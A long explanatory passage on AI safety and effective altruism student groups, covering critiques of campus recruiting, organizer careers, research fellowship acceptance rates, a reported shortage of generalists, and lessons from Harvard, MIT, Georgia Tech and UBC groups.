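| A friend working in one of the movement's cause areas | She never became aware of any events in her area | Probably not |

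Hawking was most disturbed by the organizers' persuasion techniques. Some introduced effective altruism by reading from prepared scripts, and some recorded details of their conversations with students in a contact database without asking. Many organizers didn't see why anyone would mind. One admitted that if there were a series of moves that would turn an undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" play them.

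By 2022, community builders were being encouraged to develop their own views on topics such as AI safety. Hawking welcomed this but did not think it would solve the problem, because people who understand AI safety can still put others off in all the other ways. A well-informed organizer who used a script and a database would have repelled Hawking just as much.

Organizers' ignorance does put some people off, though. *Quadratic Reciprocity's Shortform*, a series of short pseudonymous forum posts, described a common type of organizer who joined for social reasons and used the movement's vocabulary without really understanding it. The writer would not have been excited about a promising student first meeting the movement through such a person, but thought the problem was probably smaller at top universities.

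Hawking traced the problem to community builders' goal of producing "highly engaged" members, which they pursued because such members are easy to recognize and count. The people who set that strategy also cared about good reasoning and a healthy culture, but by the time it reached a second-year student, the goal had become making more people enthusiastic. An organizer with this goal will prefer a newcomer who accepts the arguments at once to one who wants to dispute them.

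Hawking thought this would filter out some of the most useful people. When the movement's leaders listed the talents they lacked, they ranked policy expertise, management, setting priorities, entrepreneurship and social skills above technical expertise in AI. Hawking guessed, without data, that people with some of these skills, especially setting priorities, are slower to accept a new set of arguments. One reader replied that it was just as easy to imagine groups attracting sceptics and losing aimless believers.

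Fast growth also produces inexperienced leaders. Hawking imagined an organizer who creates ten highly engaged members in a year, two of whom can do the same work. If all the organizers continued at this rate, there would be three after one year, nine after two and 27 after three. Two thirds of them would always be in their first year, even though only a fifth of recruits become organizers.

An organizer who had worked in Cambridge since 2015 shared many of Hawking's concerns. The organizer said that at a fair for new students, people at a table further along from the effective altruism one overheard about ten groups of three discussing whether the movement was a cult. That was roughly 1–2% of the 2,000 to 3,000 people who passed through, not counting anyone who kept the thought to themselves. A sceptical reader didn't want the movement to give up useful tools because of a few teenagers' remarks,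 and preferred to hear from capable people who shared its goals but had decided against joining after careful thought.

### Whether student clubs suited AI safety

In 2022, when many university organizers were considering turning their groups towards AI safety, another critic thought campus organizing was the wrong model for that cause in particular. The critic doubted that anyone could sustain a community around a cause in which fewer than 1% of members would get jobs, and expected much of the organizers' effort to be wasted. They suggested that organizers leave their groups and recruit for specific AI safety jobs instead, though there would probably be fewer such positions than organizers.

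The 1% figure came from recent hiring rounds at two AI safety employers, so it poorly predicts what becomes of a group's members, because one person may apply to many employers and members can also go into policy or work at other companies. A reader pointed out that ordinary AI clubs thrive even though good AI jobs are hard to get. The Georgia Tech group, founded the year before, already had more than 35 people in its AI safety course and was thinking of starting a separate club.

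The later spread of AI safety groups has shown that such clubs could last, but the critic's point about wasted effort is harder to dismiss. In the same discussion, the critic argued that central courses and skill-building workshops open to students from many universities could achieve most of what a successful club would, with far less of the organizers' time. The reader replied that people engage more readily with something local and in person, but thought that careful advertising and a weekly group meal could make up some of the difference. This arrangement would also reduce how much a student organizer has to know, because the people who write the course supply the expertise.

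### Organizing as a job

If organizing trapped people, many organizers would have stayed in it. One paid organizer looked into this for CEA, which wanted to make community building a more attractive long-term career. The organizer interviewed ten of the twelve former grantees they approached, most of whom had run city or national groups, and received survey responses from 12 of about 30 current grantees. The study did not include university organizers.

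Over 90% of people in the program left within three years. The interviewees had stayed for a median of about two years, and none still did community building. Most had found a job that interested them more and in which they expected to have more impact. Many had seen organizing as temporary from the start, and nobody thought that better pay or support would have kept them for long.

These findings are evidence against the idea that able people get stuck in organizing, at least for professionals. They don't show how many went into object-level work, and people who left on bad terms may have been less willing to talk. But the interviewees who wanted careers outside the movement complained that organizing had given them little to show other employers. In August 2022, another critic of the movement's community life warned that people whose main experience was community building might struggle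 to find a stimulating job elsewhere.

Organizers' main complaint about their conditions was insecurity. Grants usually lasted a year, which could make it impossible to get a mortgage, and organizers saw no path to higher pay as they gained experience. They often worked alone, without an experienced person to consult or a reliable way to tell whether they were doing well. CEA had just begun to raise pay and had issued its first two-year grant. About 75% of the current organizers didn't know how long they would stay, and only about 15% planned to stay three years or more.

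Organizers therefore tend to leave at about the time they become good at the job. If organizers improve with practice, as the interviewer believed, short grants help explain why novices lead so many groups, in cities as well as at universities. Unlike students, who have to leave when they graduate, professionals could stay.

More recently, a former community builder in Barcelona gave a similar account in *Running a professional engine on hobbyist fuel*. After eight months in the job, the writer recalled a call in which the group's grant evaluator said that their way of assessing community building probably wasn't the right one. When the group asked its funders how to improve its work, the answer was too vague to use. A reader warned newcomers that organizers often start with unpaid work, hoping a funder will later pay for it, and that their prospects depend on the movement's reputation.

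The grants program whose organizers CEA studied continues to fund its groups, but EA Funds is replacing CEA as the evaluator of its grants, according to the 2026 announcement *Transitioning the Community Building Grants Program*.

### Why students drifted into organizing

Ease of entry has the best support of the causes these accounts suggest, because the evidence for it consists of dates rather than interpretations of other people's motives. Banerjee became president within months of discovering effective altruism. Hawking had met student group leaders who had known about it for less than ten months. The August 2022 critic explained the appeal of community building with the example of a young economics student whose expertise could be very useful in ten years but who wants to contribute now. Students could start community building at once, whereas research took years to learn and the best-known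 employers turned most applicants away.

Once students had started organizing, the workload kept them at it. *Self-investment I think community builders should do*, a forum post from July 2022, attributed lost study time partly to the difficulty of refusing requests from members. It also noted that inexperienced people misjudge how long unfamiliar projects take. An organizer who sets aside a quarter of the week for learning may therefore end up with much less, without having decided that learning matters less. Workload could explain the same complaint as a culture of recruitment.

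Money probably mattered less than critics thought, although funders approved student groups readily. The EA Infrastructure Fund accepted 78.5% of applications from September to December 2021, compared with just under 71% in the periods before and after, according to Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues. They suspected that the rate rose because an unusually large share of applications came from university groups, which the fund accepted more often than others. Easy access to money doesn't show that students organized because of it.

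Two people who had been paid to organize as students disagreed about the effect of the pay. Banerjee thought most organizers came from wealthy families and did not work much more because they were paid. The head of CEA's university groups team had worked several part-time jobs in college, and pay had allowed her to spend that time on her group instead. A former Columbia student worried that high pay would attract people who mainly wanted money. Another commenter replied that nobody advertised the grants like ordinary jobs, and that applicants were interviewed and had to meet requirements such as a minimum weekly commitment. Coefficient Giving, the main source of such pay, closed its university program in July 2025.

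There is good evidence of social reward for beliefs, but less for career choices. Banerjee gained approval at events by saying that he cared about AI safety, while people who doubted its importance had to justify themselves. But readers who had dealt with senior people in the movement said those people had pressed them for reasons even when they agreed. One reader concluded that the uncritical approval came mostly from group leaders and other students. *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, a 2026 critique, attributed much of the movement's convergence in views to selection, incentives and the way people do community building.

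CEA's interviewer found that professional community builders worried about their low status and wanted the movement to value their work more. A student could win friends and approval by running a campus group, but a career in organizing offered less of either. This may be another reason so many people stopped organizing after a year or two.

Several accounts describe imitation. Banerjee ran a retreat because good organizers ran retreats, and Williamson's recruits promoted the group because its leaders did. One of her readers had also seen fast-growing groups win praise and other groups ask how to copy them. Another reader agreed from experience that marketers mostly recruited more marketers. But nobody had counted how many recruits became organizers, or compared them with recruits from groups that focused on study.

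It is uncertain how much funders' metrics contributed. The reader who described the praise for fast growth suspected that funders judged renewals partly by the number of highly engaged members, but wasn't sure. The report on CEA's paid organizers is firmer evidence that people used such counts to identify good organizers. To show how much organizers differ in impact, it cited a Brown University organizer whose group went from zero to 37 highly engaged members in a year, and a Stanford group whose introductory fellowship attracted 195 participants, though neither number measures whether anyone later did useful work.

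The people who set recruiting strategy for student groups may never learn whether it works. One commenter contrasted them with startup founders, who work alongside the people they hire and soon learn whether they chose well. A bad recruiting method can therefore spread to many campuses before anyone who could stop it sees the results.

### Whose accounts are missing

People with a grievance had more reason to write these accounts than organizers who enjoyed the year and went on to graduate school. Banerjee had just left the movement, and Hawking had avoided it as a student. The accounts are good evidence that the events they describe happened and of how they felt, but poor evidence of how often such events happened.

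A few satisfied organizers replied. One ran a group at the University of Waterloo in Canada that offered no introductory fellowship and paid nobody. It helped students with projects such as a cheap air purifier and a cybersecurity algorithm, whether or not the students identified with the movement. The organizer had seen none of the problems Banerjee described and suggested that Columbia's group was the one that needed fixing. The leader of another student group knew people likely to do good work who said they would never have become involved otherwise. This leader doubted that studying instead would have multiplied their own impact as much.

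Two people who had watched the movement for years disagreed about what its most successful student organizers knew. One, who wanted two or three students in each group to concentrate on outreach, recalled that many of the best recruiters had little involvement with other work, and that they had put some people off. Cotton-Barratt thought, though he wasn't sure, that some of them had become almost obsessive about understanding the problems. Neither gave names or numbers.

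Asking people why they left is also difficult. Hawking pointed out that someone who walks out of an introductory talk owes the organizers no explanation and may give a vague one to end the conversation. Hawking suggested offering pizza in exchange for honest opinions from people who had dropped out of introductory fellowships.

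## Counts of research places and unfilled generalist jobs

Students may also have drifted into organizing because they could not get research placements. If so, applicants should have far outnumbered places, and some rejected applicants should have gone on to run groups. Research programs have published counts of applicants and places for 2025 and 2026, but very little about what rejected applicants did next.

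### Applicants and places

MATS accepted 33% of its applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications. In summer 2025 it accepted 4.3% of those who completed the first stage and about 7% of those who completed every stage. It had 98 participants that summer (MATS, 2025), which implies roughly 2,300 applicants. For summer 2026, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) gives 2,203 applicants and 126 offers.

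| Program and round | Applicants | Places or offers | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2025 | about 2,300 | 98 | 4.3% |
| MATS, summer 2026, all tracks | 2,203 | 126 | 5.7% |
| MATS 2026, experimental research | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4% |
| MATS 2026, technical governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |
| MATS 2026, theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2% |
| MATS 2026, policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| MATS 2026, computing infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2% |
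| SPAR, latest 2026 round | 6,000 | over 500 expected | over 8% |

MATS applicants could choose several tracks, so the tracks' applicant pools overlap. At the second stage, a language model graded applicants' materials, and 804 of 1,991 went through. In the experimental track, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical skills such as programming 35%, and soft skills 15%. Two years of running a student group would presumably count mainly towards soft skills.

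SPAR, which Kairos runs, pairs newcomers with research mentors remotely and part-time. Kairos says it had more than 300 participants in autumn 2025. A year later, Kairos (2026) reported 6,000 applications for the latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Many of the additional applications were weak, and the number of strong ones grew more slowly than the total.

Other programs seem harder to enter. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the field's hiring needs, reports from its author's unpublished research that many technical fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Many also take fewer people than they have room for, so money and space are not the only limits. In the discussion of *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?*, one participant guessed that acceptance rates had held steady for about two years because places had grown along with interest.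 Pivotal, another research fellowship, went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025.

These rates make research look harder to enter than it is, because they count applications to one program and keen applicants apply to many. Someone who made ten applications, each with an independent 5% chance, would have about a 40% chance of at least one offer (1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40). In practice the chances are not independent, because the programs look for similar people. The strongest applicants collect several offers, and the rest may get none.

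### Whether rejection produced organizers

The timing doesn't fit this explanation well. Critics complained about too many organizers in 2022, when MATS was accepting a third of its applicants. By 2026, when MATS turned down more than 2,000 people in a single round, the complaint was that too few able people wanted to do anything except research.

But a high acceptance rate in 2022 doesn't mean that research places were plentiful. MATS had only just opened to the public, and acceptance rates don't count students who knew of no program to apply to. Kairos staff think that generalist work has since lost people because research programs have grown, people are anxious about how soon powerful AI will arrive, and some older ways into it have closed. They give no figures for the change, but if they are right, the scarcity of research places did push students towards organizing, though most of those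 students had not been rejected by a program.

None of these counts tracks what rejected applicants did next, so the claim that rejection led people to become organizers rests on anecdote. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, published in 2026, comes closest to describing what happens after a rejection. Its author, who had received a number of rejections, collected letters from more than 20 programs. Almost all of the programs told people to apply again. Nearly half recommended BlueDot's courses, which many applicants had presumably already taken, and several suggested publishing some work. For people who want to start at once, the author's chart of next steps suggests joining a university group or running a local event. Rejection could plausibly lead to organizing this way, but the review doesn't report whether anyone followed the suggestion.

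Better data may come from Talent Commons, a database that Kairos is testing with a few other organizations. It holds information about program participants and job applicants, shared with their consent. If enough programs join and also record rejected applicants, someone could check how many of those applicants were running a group a year later.

### An applicant's complaint in 2025

In August 2025 a graduate of Non-Trivial, a selective fellowship for people who have not yet started university, wrote that they had expected to progress to the next stage fairly easily, but spent six months reading career advice and applying to fellowships without success. They then spent about 30 hours studying how people enter AI safety, and looked for collaborators to improve the process.

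In this case the author went into meta work after being rejected, but not into running a student group. The author had not been to university, so this is also a poor example of a trained researcher forced into organizing. One reader asked whether most of the applications had been to the highly competitive paid programs. The reader thought people more usually took an introductory course, applied to the paid programs in case one accepted them, did an unpaid part-time project through SPAR or a similar program, and then applied to the paid ones again. Another reader replied that SPAR was no longer easy to get into.

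The author mainly complained that the ways into the field served researchers. They counted more than 20 full-time fellowships. Only three were for other kinds of work, and each of those accepted at most 2% of applicants. As a result, they thought, research programs turned away people who might have been outstanding at advocacy or management, and newcomers took the list of programs as a sign that research was the only way to help. They also thought an employer choosing a manager would trust a former research fellow over an experienced manager from outside, because the fellowship showed commitment to the cause.

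A person who had hired for several such jobs disputed the last point. They would rather hire the former fellow, but for a different reason. They could teach a researcher to manage people, and had done so, but could not give a manager enough technical understanding to set priorities well. A mathematics researcher and former civil servant agreed. They had once taught mathematics to non-technical people at an effective altruism organization, and all the students dropped out.

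Both replies concern people who decide what a technical team should work on, which requires judging research. They apply less to people who run events or advise students. The author had also relied on a survey of 25 effective altruism leaders, which was not specifically about AI safety. The skills those leaders most wanted were leadership, policy expertise and media work.

### The shortage reported in 2026

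In April 2026, Topaz, a co-director of Kairos, and three colleagues argued that AI safety's biggest talent gap was generalists rather than researchers. They estimated that about 20 research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, seven or eight times the roughly 300 that about seven other fellowships would train.

Each total combines very different roles. The research total runs from full-time paid posts to part-time unpaid projects, and SPAR's latest round alone would supply at least a fifth of it. The estimate also relies partly on extrapolation from data that end in late 2024. The 300 include journalists, communicators and founders of organizations, as well as fellows of two programs that lead to policy careers in Washington and Brussels. Policy is object-level work, so this is not a count of people trained to recruit. It does include Pathfinder, which by late 2026 supported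 over 100 student organizers a semester, so student organizers may make up a third or more of the "non-research" fellows.

Few of these organizers make organizing a career. Kairos staff estimated that organizations hire only 5 to 10 field-building generalists a year from Pathfinder and from Astra, a fellowship with a few field-building places. The vast majority of Pathfinder's participants still intended to become researchers.

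The post's strongest evidence of a shortage comes from hiring. Research vacancies often drew dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often drew hundreds of applications but only zero to five people who were committed to the cause, knew the field reasonably well and were generally competent. The staff based this on their own hiring and on reports from unnamed organizations in their networks. They had also talked to about 30 senior leaders in six months. Outsiders cannot check the applicants against the employers' standards, but the gap is so large that moderate exaggeration would not change the conclusion.

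Two other reviews from the same spring used different methods and reached partly similar conclusions. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* drew on about three years of posts and documents and on five interviews with senior operations staff. It found that field-builders and operations staff were hard to hire, especially at senior levels. It also found a shortage of experienced researchers, including research managers, who organize and support other people's research and need not be great researchers themselves. The author had been in AI safety for four months and warned that a few organizations, notably MATS and Coefficient Giving, had written much of the source material.

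Two people trying to enter the field from business and technology conducted the other review. They wrote to about 20 organizations, held seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and received one written reply. Most of their contacts worked in field-building and governance, few in technical research. Their contacts said that organizations filled vacancies mostly through personal connections and that open hiring rounds often failed. But one leader of a small research organization said hiring was no longer among its main problems, because a referral had supplied the right person. Someone who matched candidates to jobs said about half of the roles they filled in a year were close to operations.

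The three reviews are not fully independent. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* used the Kairos estimate of research fellows, and the interviewers and Topaz both commented on it before publication. The interviewers did not know about the Kairos post until their final draft, so their support is more independent, but it comes from a very small sample.

### How a surplus and a shortage can coexist

A campus can have too many organizers while employers have too few generalists, because employers want something the students don't yet have. The reviews differ on what that is.

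Kairos and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* put most weight on context, or roughly, knowing what the field is doing and what it needs. Like Cotton-Barratt, both exempt specialists such as accountants and lawyers, whom organizations can hire from outside. Someone who chooses participants for a program or advises donors has to notice opportunities that an outsider would miss. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that people can't learn this from reading groups alone. Its author had organized effective altruism groups and described the road from there to useful field-building as "long and bumpy". A place on Astra's field-building track gave the author six months of full-time work, a mentor and contacts.

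The author also wrote that almost no pools of field-builders exist outside effective altruism and AI safety. When a reader questioned this, the author replied that such people do exist, but employers have no obvious community in which to find them. Another reader was still astonished, since the environmental, labour, religious and social justice movements have decades of practice in recruiting people and running chapters, and many of their networks are on sites like LinkedIn. If that reader is right, the shortage is partly due to employers not searching for these people.

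Several of the people interviewed for the other review thought experience was the scarcer quality. They thought a competent senior professional could pick up enough context in weeks, whereas judgment about managing people, money and institutions takes years. They saw no shortage of motivated junior generalists. A reader who had run an AI safety organization doubted that anyone could learn the context in weeks without a lot of individual mentoring. He thought people often believe they have understood the field's different worldviews when they have only learned a summary.

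Student organizers fall short on either view. They have more context than an outside manager but usually not enough to set strategy, and they have run reading groups and retreats rather than payrolls or teams. A small organization has nobody free to train them. One reader of the 2025 complaint suggested that employers hesitate to take on operations interns because bad operations can damage the whole organization, while a beginner's research seldom hurts anyone.

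A research fellowship may not supply the context either. In late 2025 a person who hired for an AI safety organization complained that half of MATS's participants could not explain why AI might threaten human survival. MATS staff rejected this and said that participants' technical ability had risen. But they agreed that mentors increasingly chose people for research skill over knowledge of strategy, and thought this was good. The field has therefore built a large system to train people to do the work, but has done much less to teach them to judge what the field needs.

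The word "generalist" also covers people with different specialties and levels of skill. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) uses it for a specialist in anything except research or policy. Marais, a freelance web designer, spent six months on the transition, took courses and redesigned websites for two organizations as a volunteer. Career advisers kept saying that the field needed these skills, but Marais had no paid contract by June. One commenter argued that people should stop saying the field lacks generalists when it lacks only highly skilled ones. A hiring manager replied that this is hard to convey in a job advertisement, because "senior" suggests age and asking for "highly skilled" people mainly selects for confidence.

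Kairos was offering generalists $105,000 to $145,000, and up to $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area, after Coefficient Giving had granted it $50 million for two years. Employers wouldn't need to offer such salaries if the demands on applicants came only from too many candidates and too little money, as another reader of Marais's post thought. High pay for a few people alongside unpaid work for many fits a field that competes for proven staff and does little to train new ones.

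Most organizers also aren't candidates for these jobs. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, most leaders of university AI safety groups want to become researchers, partly because they study computer science and research pays better. The number of campus organizers is therefore a poor guide to how many would apply to run a program.

### The Generator Residency

In its April post, Kairos announced the Generator Residency, a program for generalists that it runs with Constellation, an AI safety hub in Berkeley. The organizers planned to take 15 to 30 people for three months and pay them $6,000 a month plus housing and travel. Residents would propose their own projects, carry them out with a budget and advice from experienced staff, and then get help finding a job. The organizers hoped to place most residents who wanted full-time work within 12 months of the program's end.

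Competition was stiff enough to cause resentment. *On revolutionary love in AI safety* (2026) describes a BlueDot panel in May on the need for generalists, where people the residency had just rejected became frustrated in the chat.

The first cohort had 27 residents. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* names 25 of them, and about 20 were mainly recruiting, teaching or connecting other people. One helped lead Stanford's AI safety group, and another planned to place experienced organizers full-time with university groups that lacked them. Others arranged a weekend on AI safety for 40 champion debaters and a workshop for mid-career professionals. A few were closer to object-level work, including one who built tools for studying the welfare of AI models.

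On its own, this looks like the first sign of the meta trap, in which recruits become recruiters, but a program for generalists was bound to attract such projects, and some of them move people towards direct work. For example, two residents created an eight-day course in Washington for 15 technical AI safety professionals considering policy careers. Judging these projects fairly requires knowing where the people they recruit end up, which nobody could know by the end of the summer.

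Kairos has called the first cohort successful but has published no placement figures. Its 12-month target runs until August 2027. Other programs have followed the same idea. MATS (2026) added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026, and early-career generalists who had faced the gap themselves started Gen Stream, a small London program.

### Interests, and the case for more researchers

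Many of the people who report a shortage of generalists also train them or are generalists themselves. The April post ended with an invitation to apply to Kairos's new residency. The interviewers were paying for their own move into the field and had first imagined a fellowship for people like them, and they listed both facts as possible biases. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* was written by someone who held a field-building fellowship. Kairos also had a reason to argue the opposite, because it runs SPAR and could have used that argument to expand it.

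People who run programs also see the applications, so their interest doesn't make them wrong. *Concrete generalist projects in AI safety and how to do them* lists work that remained undone after interviews with dozens of professionals, and explains that the people able to notice such problems had no time to fix them. This list also came from preparations for the residency. Independent evidence would be a count of vacancies that recorded how long they stayed open and whom employers hired, and none of the reviews had one.

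The Kairos staff said the shortage of strong researchers was far from solved, but that additional researchers outside the top 10% now brought smaller returns. They also thought AI might automate safety research sooner than most other work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found that organizations especially want researchers who can work without supervision and mentor others. It also reported demand for people in AI security, since nearly half of the AI companies' vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board listed information security skills.

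Hiring senior researchers can't by itself solve a shortage of them, because somebody has to train the next ones. Cutting junior places would make the shortage worse in a few years, unless AI systems take over the work first. Selection is also imprecise. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that even the best assessments predict job performance only moderately. In summer 2026, MATS's mentors ranked 63 people who ended up on its waiting list, some of whom could probably have done useful research.

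The hiring manager and the mathematician who answered the 2025 complaint make the strongest argument for training more researchers. If researchers can learn to manage but few managers can learn to judge research, a research place may eventually produce a leader as well. The argument is weaker for field-building, where much of the work is finding, advising and organizing people, and Kairos staff say research fellows rarely go into it.

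## Reports from groups led by people with research experience

Few research fellows choose field-building as a career, but some researchers help lead student groups alongside their own work. Harvard and MIT students recruited researchers to do this in autumn 2022. Their experience and later reports from other universities come closest to testing whether better-informed leaders keep a group out of the meta trap.

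### Harvard and MIT in autumn 2022

*Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (December 2022), written by organizers of both groups, describes their expansion over a semester. At the start, about 15 Harvard and MIT students met once a week to read alignment papers. Three months later they had two large organizations, the group now called AISST at Harvard and MIT AI Alignment (MAIA).

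All but one of the reading group leaders had done research on the topic under discussion. Most were doctoral students, and others had finished their doctorates or worked full-time as researchers. The organizers believed this experience improved the discussions and gave the programs credibility. Because their discussion leaders could explain and judge the work, these groups did not have one symptom of the meta trap from the start.

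The organizers presented alignment mainly as a set of unusual technical problems that were also extremely important, and put less stress on doing good. They advertised on the course sites and mailing lists of advanced computer science and mathematics classes, and asked members to message friends personally, often people they knew from problem-set groups. A student was therefore likely to hear about the program from a classmate, rather than through the bookable walks with a committee member that had put Hawking off.

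More than 230 people applied to the introductory fellowship, and about 130 enrolled in 13 weekly groups. About 60 were still attending when the report came out, including undergraduates, graduate students and postdocs in mathematics and computer science. Critics had feared that student groups would repel such people. The technical approach may have helped attract them, but so may the friendships, the free food and the two universities' reputations, and the organizers had no way to tell how much each contributed.

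The groups also had far more labour than most. Over a dozen organizers each worked more than ten hours a week, and several worked almost full-time. That is at least 120 hours a week, or two hours for each of the 60 people who stayed in the introductory program. However, the organizers also spent some of that time opening an office and running two retreats for 85 people. A group with expert facilitators and three part-time organizers might have done much worse.

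### Crowded-out members and early departures

The organizers had planned to spend more of the semester teaching machine learning skills and supporting research, but the introductory program took up most of their attention because it drew more strong applicants than they had expected. At MIT they ran no advanced meetings for committed members until late in the term. They wrote that they had partly fallen into "the trap of trying to appeal to newer students".

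Critics had attributed this focus on newcomers to organizers who knew only recruiting, but the Harvard and MIT leaders knew the research well and had the same focus. Newcomers arrive in large numbers at the start of the year and need attention right away, while a member who wants a research project can wait another week, and knowing the field does little to change that.

The research program had the most trouble. It paired 20 students with mentors but did not start until late October, so most of the students did little research. One organizer guessed that it had between six and ten projects and that almost none of the participants had done research before. The organizer thought the program was valuable mostly for learning, and had told students that some projects would probably not help with alignment. Most full members were too busy to take part.

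Full members could not lead introductory groups either, because the organizers had what one of them called a "wealth of over-qualified facilitators". Critics of the meta trap wanted to stop new recruits from immediately recruiting others, and this high standard did that. But it also left committed members with little to do besides the weekly meeting and end-of-semester retreats.

The organizers also could not tell from their expertise what beginners would enjoy. Many participants' favourite topic was recent research on the inner workings of neural networks, which came in the seventh and eighth weeks, after many others had left. They learned more by watching the groups. If a reading didn't interest the groups that met early in the week, the organizers tried to replace it before the later groups reached it.

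MIT's programs lost significantly more people than Harvard's. Both groups used researchers as facilitators, so expertise is unlikely to explain the difference. The organizers suggested that MIT lost more people because its programs started later, fewer friends joined together, and students disliked reading groups. MIT also had no office, so its meetings moved from classroom to classroom, while almost all of Harvard's were in one comfortable room near campus.

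MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) has since got an office and become much larger. It now counts more than 300 active members, who can use the office at all hours. It still chooses facilitators with experience of AI safety research, and in term time it assigns two of them to each section of about ten people. The growth fits the theory that the lack of an office caused the damage in 2022, but public interest in AI also rose greatly over the same years.

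Committed membership grew more slowly than sign-ups. Harvard's student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, reported in March 2023 that the Harvard group had grown to 35 Harvard and MIT students. If that count is comparable with the original 15, the group added about 20 members in a semester when 130 newcomers enrolled, though others may have joined MAIA.

### Georgia Tech's funnel

Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative began with fewer experts to call on. Yixiong and Parv wrote in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* (2025) that the group had long struggled to offer research projects because no professor was actively interested in the subject and SPAR's mentors quickly had more applicants than they could take. Until that year, only the most involved members, mostly organizers, had done any research.

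The group received over 160 applications for its introductory fellowship in 2024–25 and ran 16 cohorts of six to eight students. It estimated that fewer than 20% of participants became engaged members, which would be at most about 25 people. But more than 90% of its organizers and engaged members had come through the fellowship.

Yixiong and Parv recommended choosing facilitators who knew about AI safety and were likeable, because participants had named these as the most useful traits. They thought it was worth paying to get qualified facilitators. But they also invited promising graduates of the course to become organizers every semester, and valued first-year students partly because they could help run the group for several more years. They suggested measuring publicity by the percentage of the campus that had heard of the group. These last three practices resemble ones that critics objected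 to in 2022, even though this group cared a good deal about its facilitators' knowledge.

According to the *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025 2026*, published in July 2026, more than 15 members had won paid fellowships or full-time roles since the previous update a year earlier. The places included MATS, Astra and METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do. The retrospective does not separate organizers from other members, or short fellowships from permanent jobs.

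Georgia Tech's attendance figures allow a rough comparison with Harvard and MIT. For Georgia Tech, the last column gives the final size of the cohorts as a share of their starting size. The Harvard and MIT figures date from shortly before the programs ended.

| Program | People admitted or enrolled | Share who stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard and MIT, technical, autumn 2022 | about 130 | about 46% |
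| Harvard and MIT, governance, autumn 2022 | 15 | 93% |
| Georgia Tech, technical, 2025–26 | about 126 | about 50% |
| Georgia Tech, policy, 2025–26 | about 43 | about 85% |

Technical groups lost about half their participants, even when nearly all the facilitators were researchers, while policy groups kept most of theirs. A reader of the Harvard and MIT report suspected that the governance participants were already interested in the subject, which would explain why they stayed, regardless of the teaching. Georgia Tech now treats attrition in technical cohorts as normal and advises starting them with 10 to 12 people so that five or six remain.

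However, the attendance figures in the table don't show which students stayed. An expert facilitator might keep the two students in a cohort who could become researchers and lose the rest, while a charming beginner might lose those two and keep the rest. None of the groups reported how able the people who left had been.

Georgia Tech's group had less success with advanced programs. The organizers proposed and mentored research projects themselves, but expected only two of six to produce anything publishable, and both took much longer than planned. Participants and organizers said they had lacked time. The group also ran study groups for ARENA, a demanding course of programming exercises for future alignment researchers. It closed them because only two of about 40 participants still worked with the group, and concluded that such a course needs close supervision.

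The same material worked better at the University of British Columbia (UBC). Lucy and Josh reported in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* (2025) that few of the 15 people they admitted to an ARENA program dropped out. A computer science doctoral student who had been through MATS supervised the program in person for four hours a week, with dinner. However, participants finished only half of the introductory chapter in seven weeks.

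The supervisor thought his background had clearly helped him answer questions, but he didn't think a facilitator needed to be an active researcher. Someone who had worked through the exercises and knew the standard programming tools well should be able to do it. He attributed retention mostly to luck and food. Judging by his account, an advanced course needs someone who can explain the material, which a person could learn to do with months of preparation.

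### Technical interest or concern about the risks

The Harvard and MIT organizers noticed early that recruiting people for their technical interest had a drawback. One organizer said that many people in the research program were excited about AI but did not care much about safety. The organizer did not want to spend the groups' resources teaching machine learning to people who would use it to make AI systems more capable. The introductory course spent its first weeks on the risks, which gave people who weren't interested in them a chance to leave before the technical material began.

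Later organizers mostly preferred to state the concern at the outset. At a workshop in August 2024, organizers from several of the 13 groups that had pooled their opinions voted on tactics. They agreed, by 9 to 0.5, that advertising should mention catastrophic risks. They voted 8 to 3.5 against a proposal to be as truthful as possible even when that sounded "doomy", and 9 to 3 against selecting participants for talent over motivation.

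The founders of UBC's group defined AI safety broadly, to include bias and deepfakes as well as extinction. People who worried mainly about extinction were soon outnumbered by members who wanted to discuss present-day harms, which was not why the founders had started the group. MIT AI Alignment's *About MAIA* now introduces the group as a club "for people worried about human extinction due to AI".

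Georgia Tech is changing its teaching in the same direction. Its organizers found that talks about narrow technical papers lost the audience, so they are rewriting their course to spend more time on strategy and the reasons for concern. Harvard and MIT had wanted to reach the technical material sooner, but their participants had unusually strong backgrounds and a researcher present. Both decisions may be right for their own students. They also show that well-informed organizers can include too much technical detail because they find it interesting.

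### Graduate students and the organizer's own time

The organizers of the 13 groups were very confident that graduate students are hard to attract, especially for groups that have none, and some thought the best way to attract them was to offer a position as a leader or mentor. The organizers also agreed that nobody should run a program like ARENA unless they can help participants fix their code. Groups with several doctoral students can therefore offer the programs that attract more of them, while other groups may never begin to attract them.

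An organizer from the University of Southern California raised this with the Harvard and MIT groups in 2022. The USC group wanted a research program but had nobody with comparable experience. One of the Harvard and MIT organizers advised it to teach machine learning instead, because badly mentored projects frustrate students and might put them off AI safety.

By early 2025, many organizers expected AI to overtake human researchers within a few years, which made graduate students seem even more valuable. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, which draws on ideas from a workshop for organizers that January, urged groups to focus on graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute within two or three years. Georgia Tech adopted a similar plan. Its leaders thought that a good first-year student needs at least two years to learn enough for a job in the industry,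 while most graduate students only need to redirect research they already do.

Georgia Tech appears to have done this. Of the roughly 169 people it admitted in 2025–26, about 72 were master's or doctoral students and 70 were undergraduates. That is a much larger share of graduate students than one would expect from the 13 groups' experience, though only about 20 of them were doctoral students.

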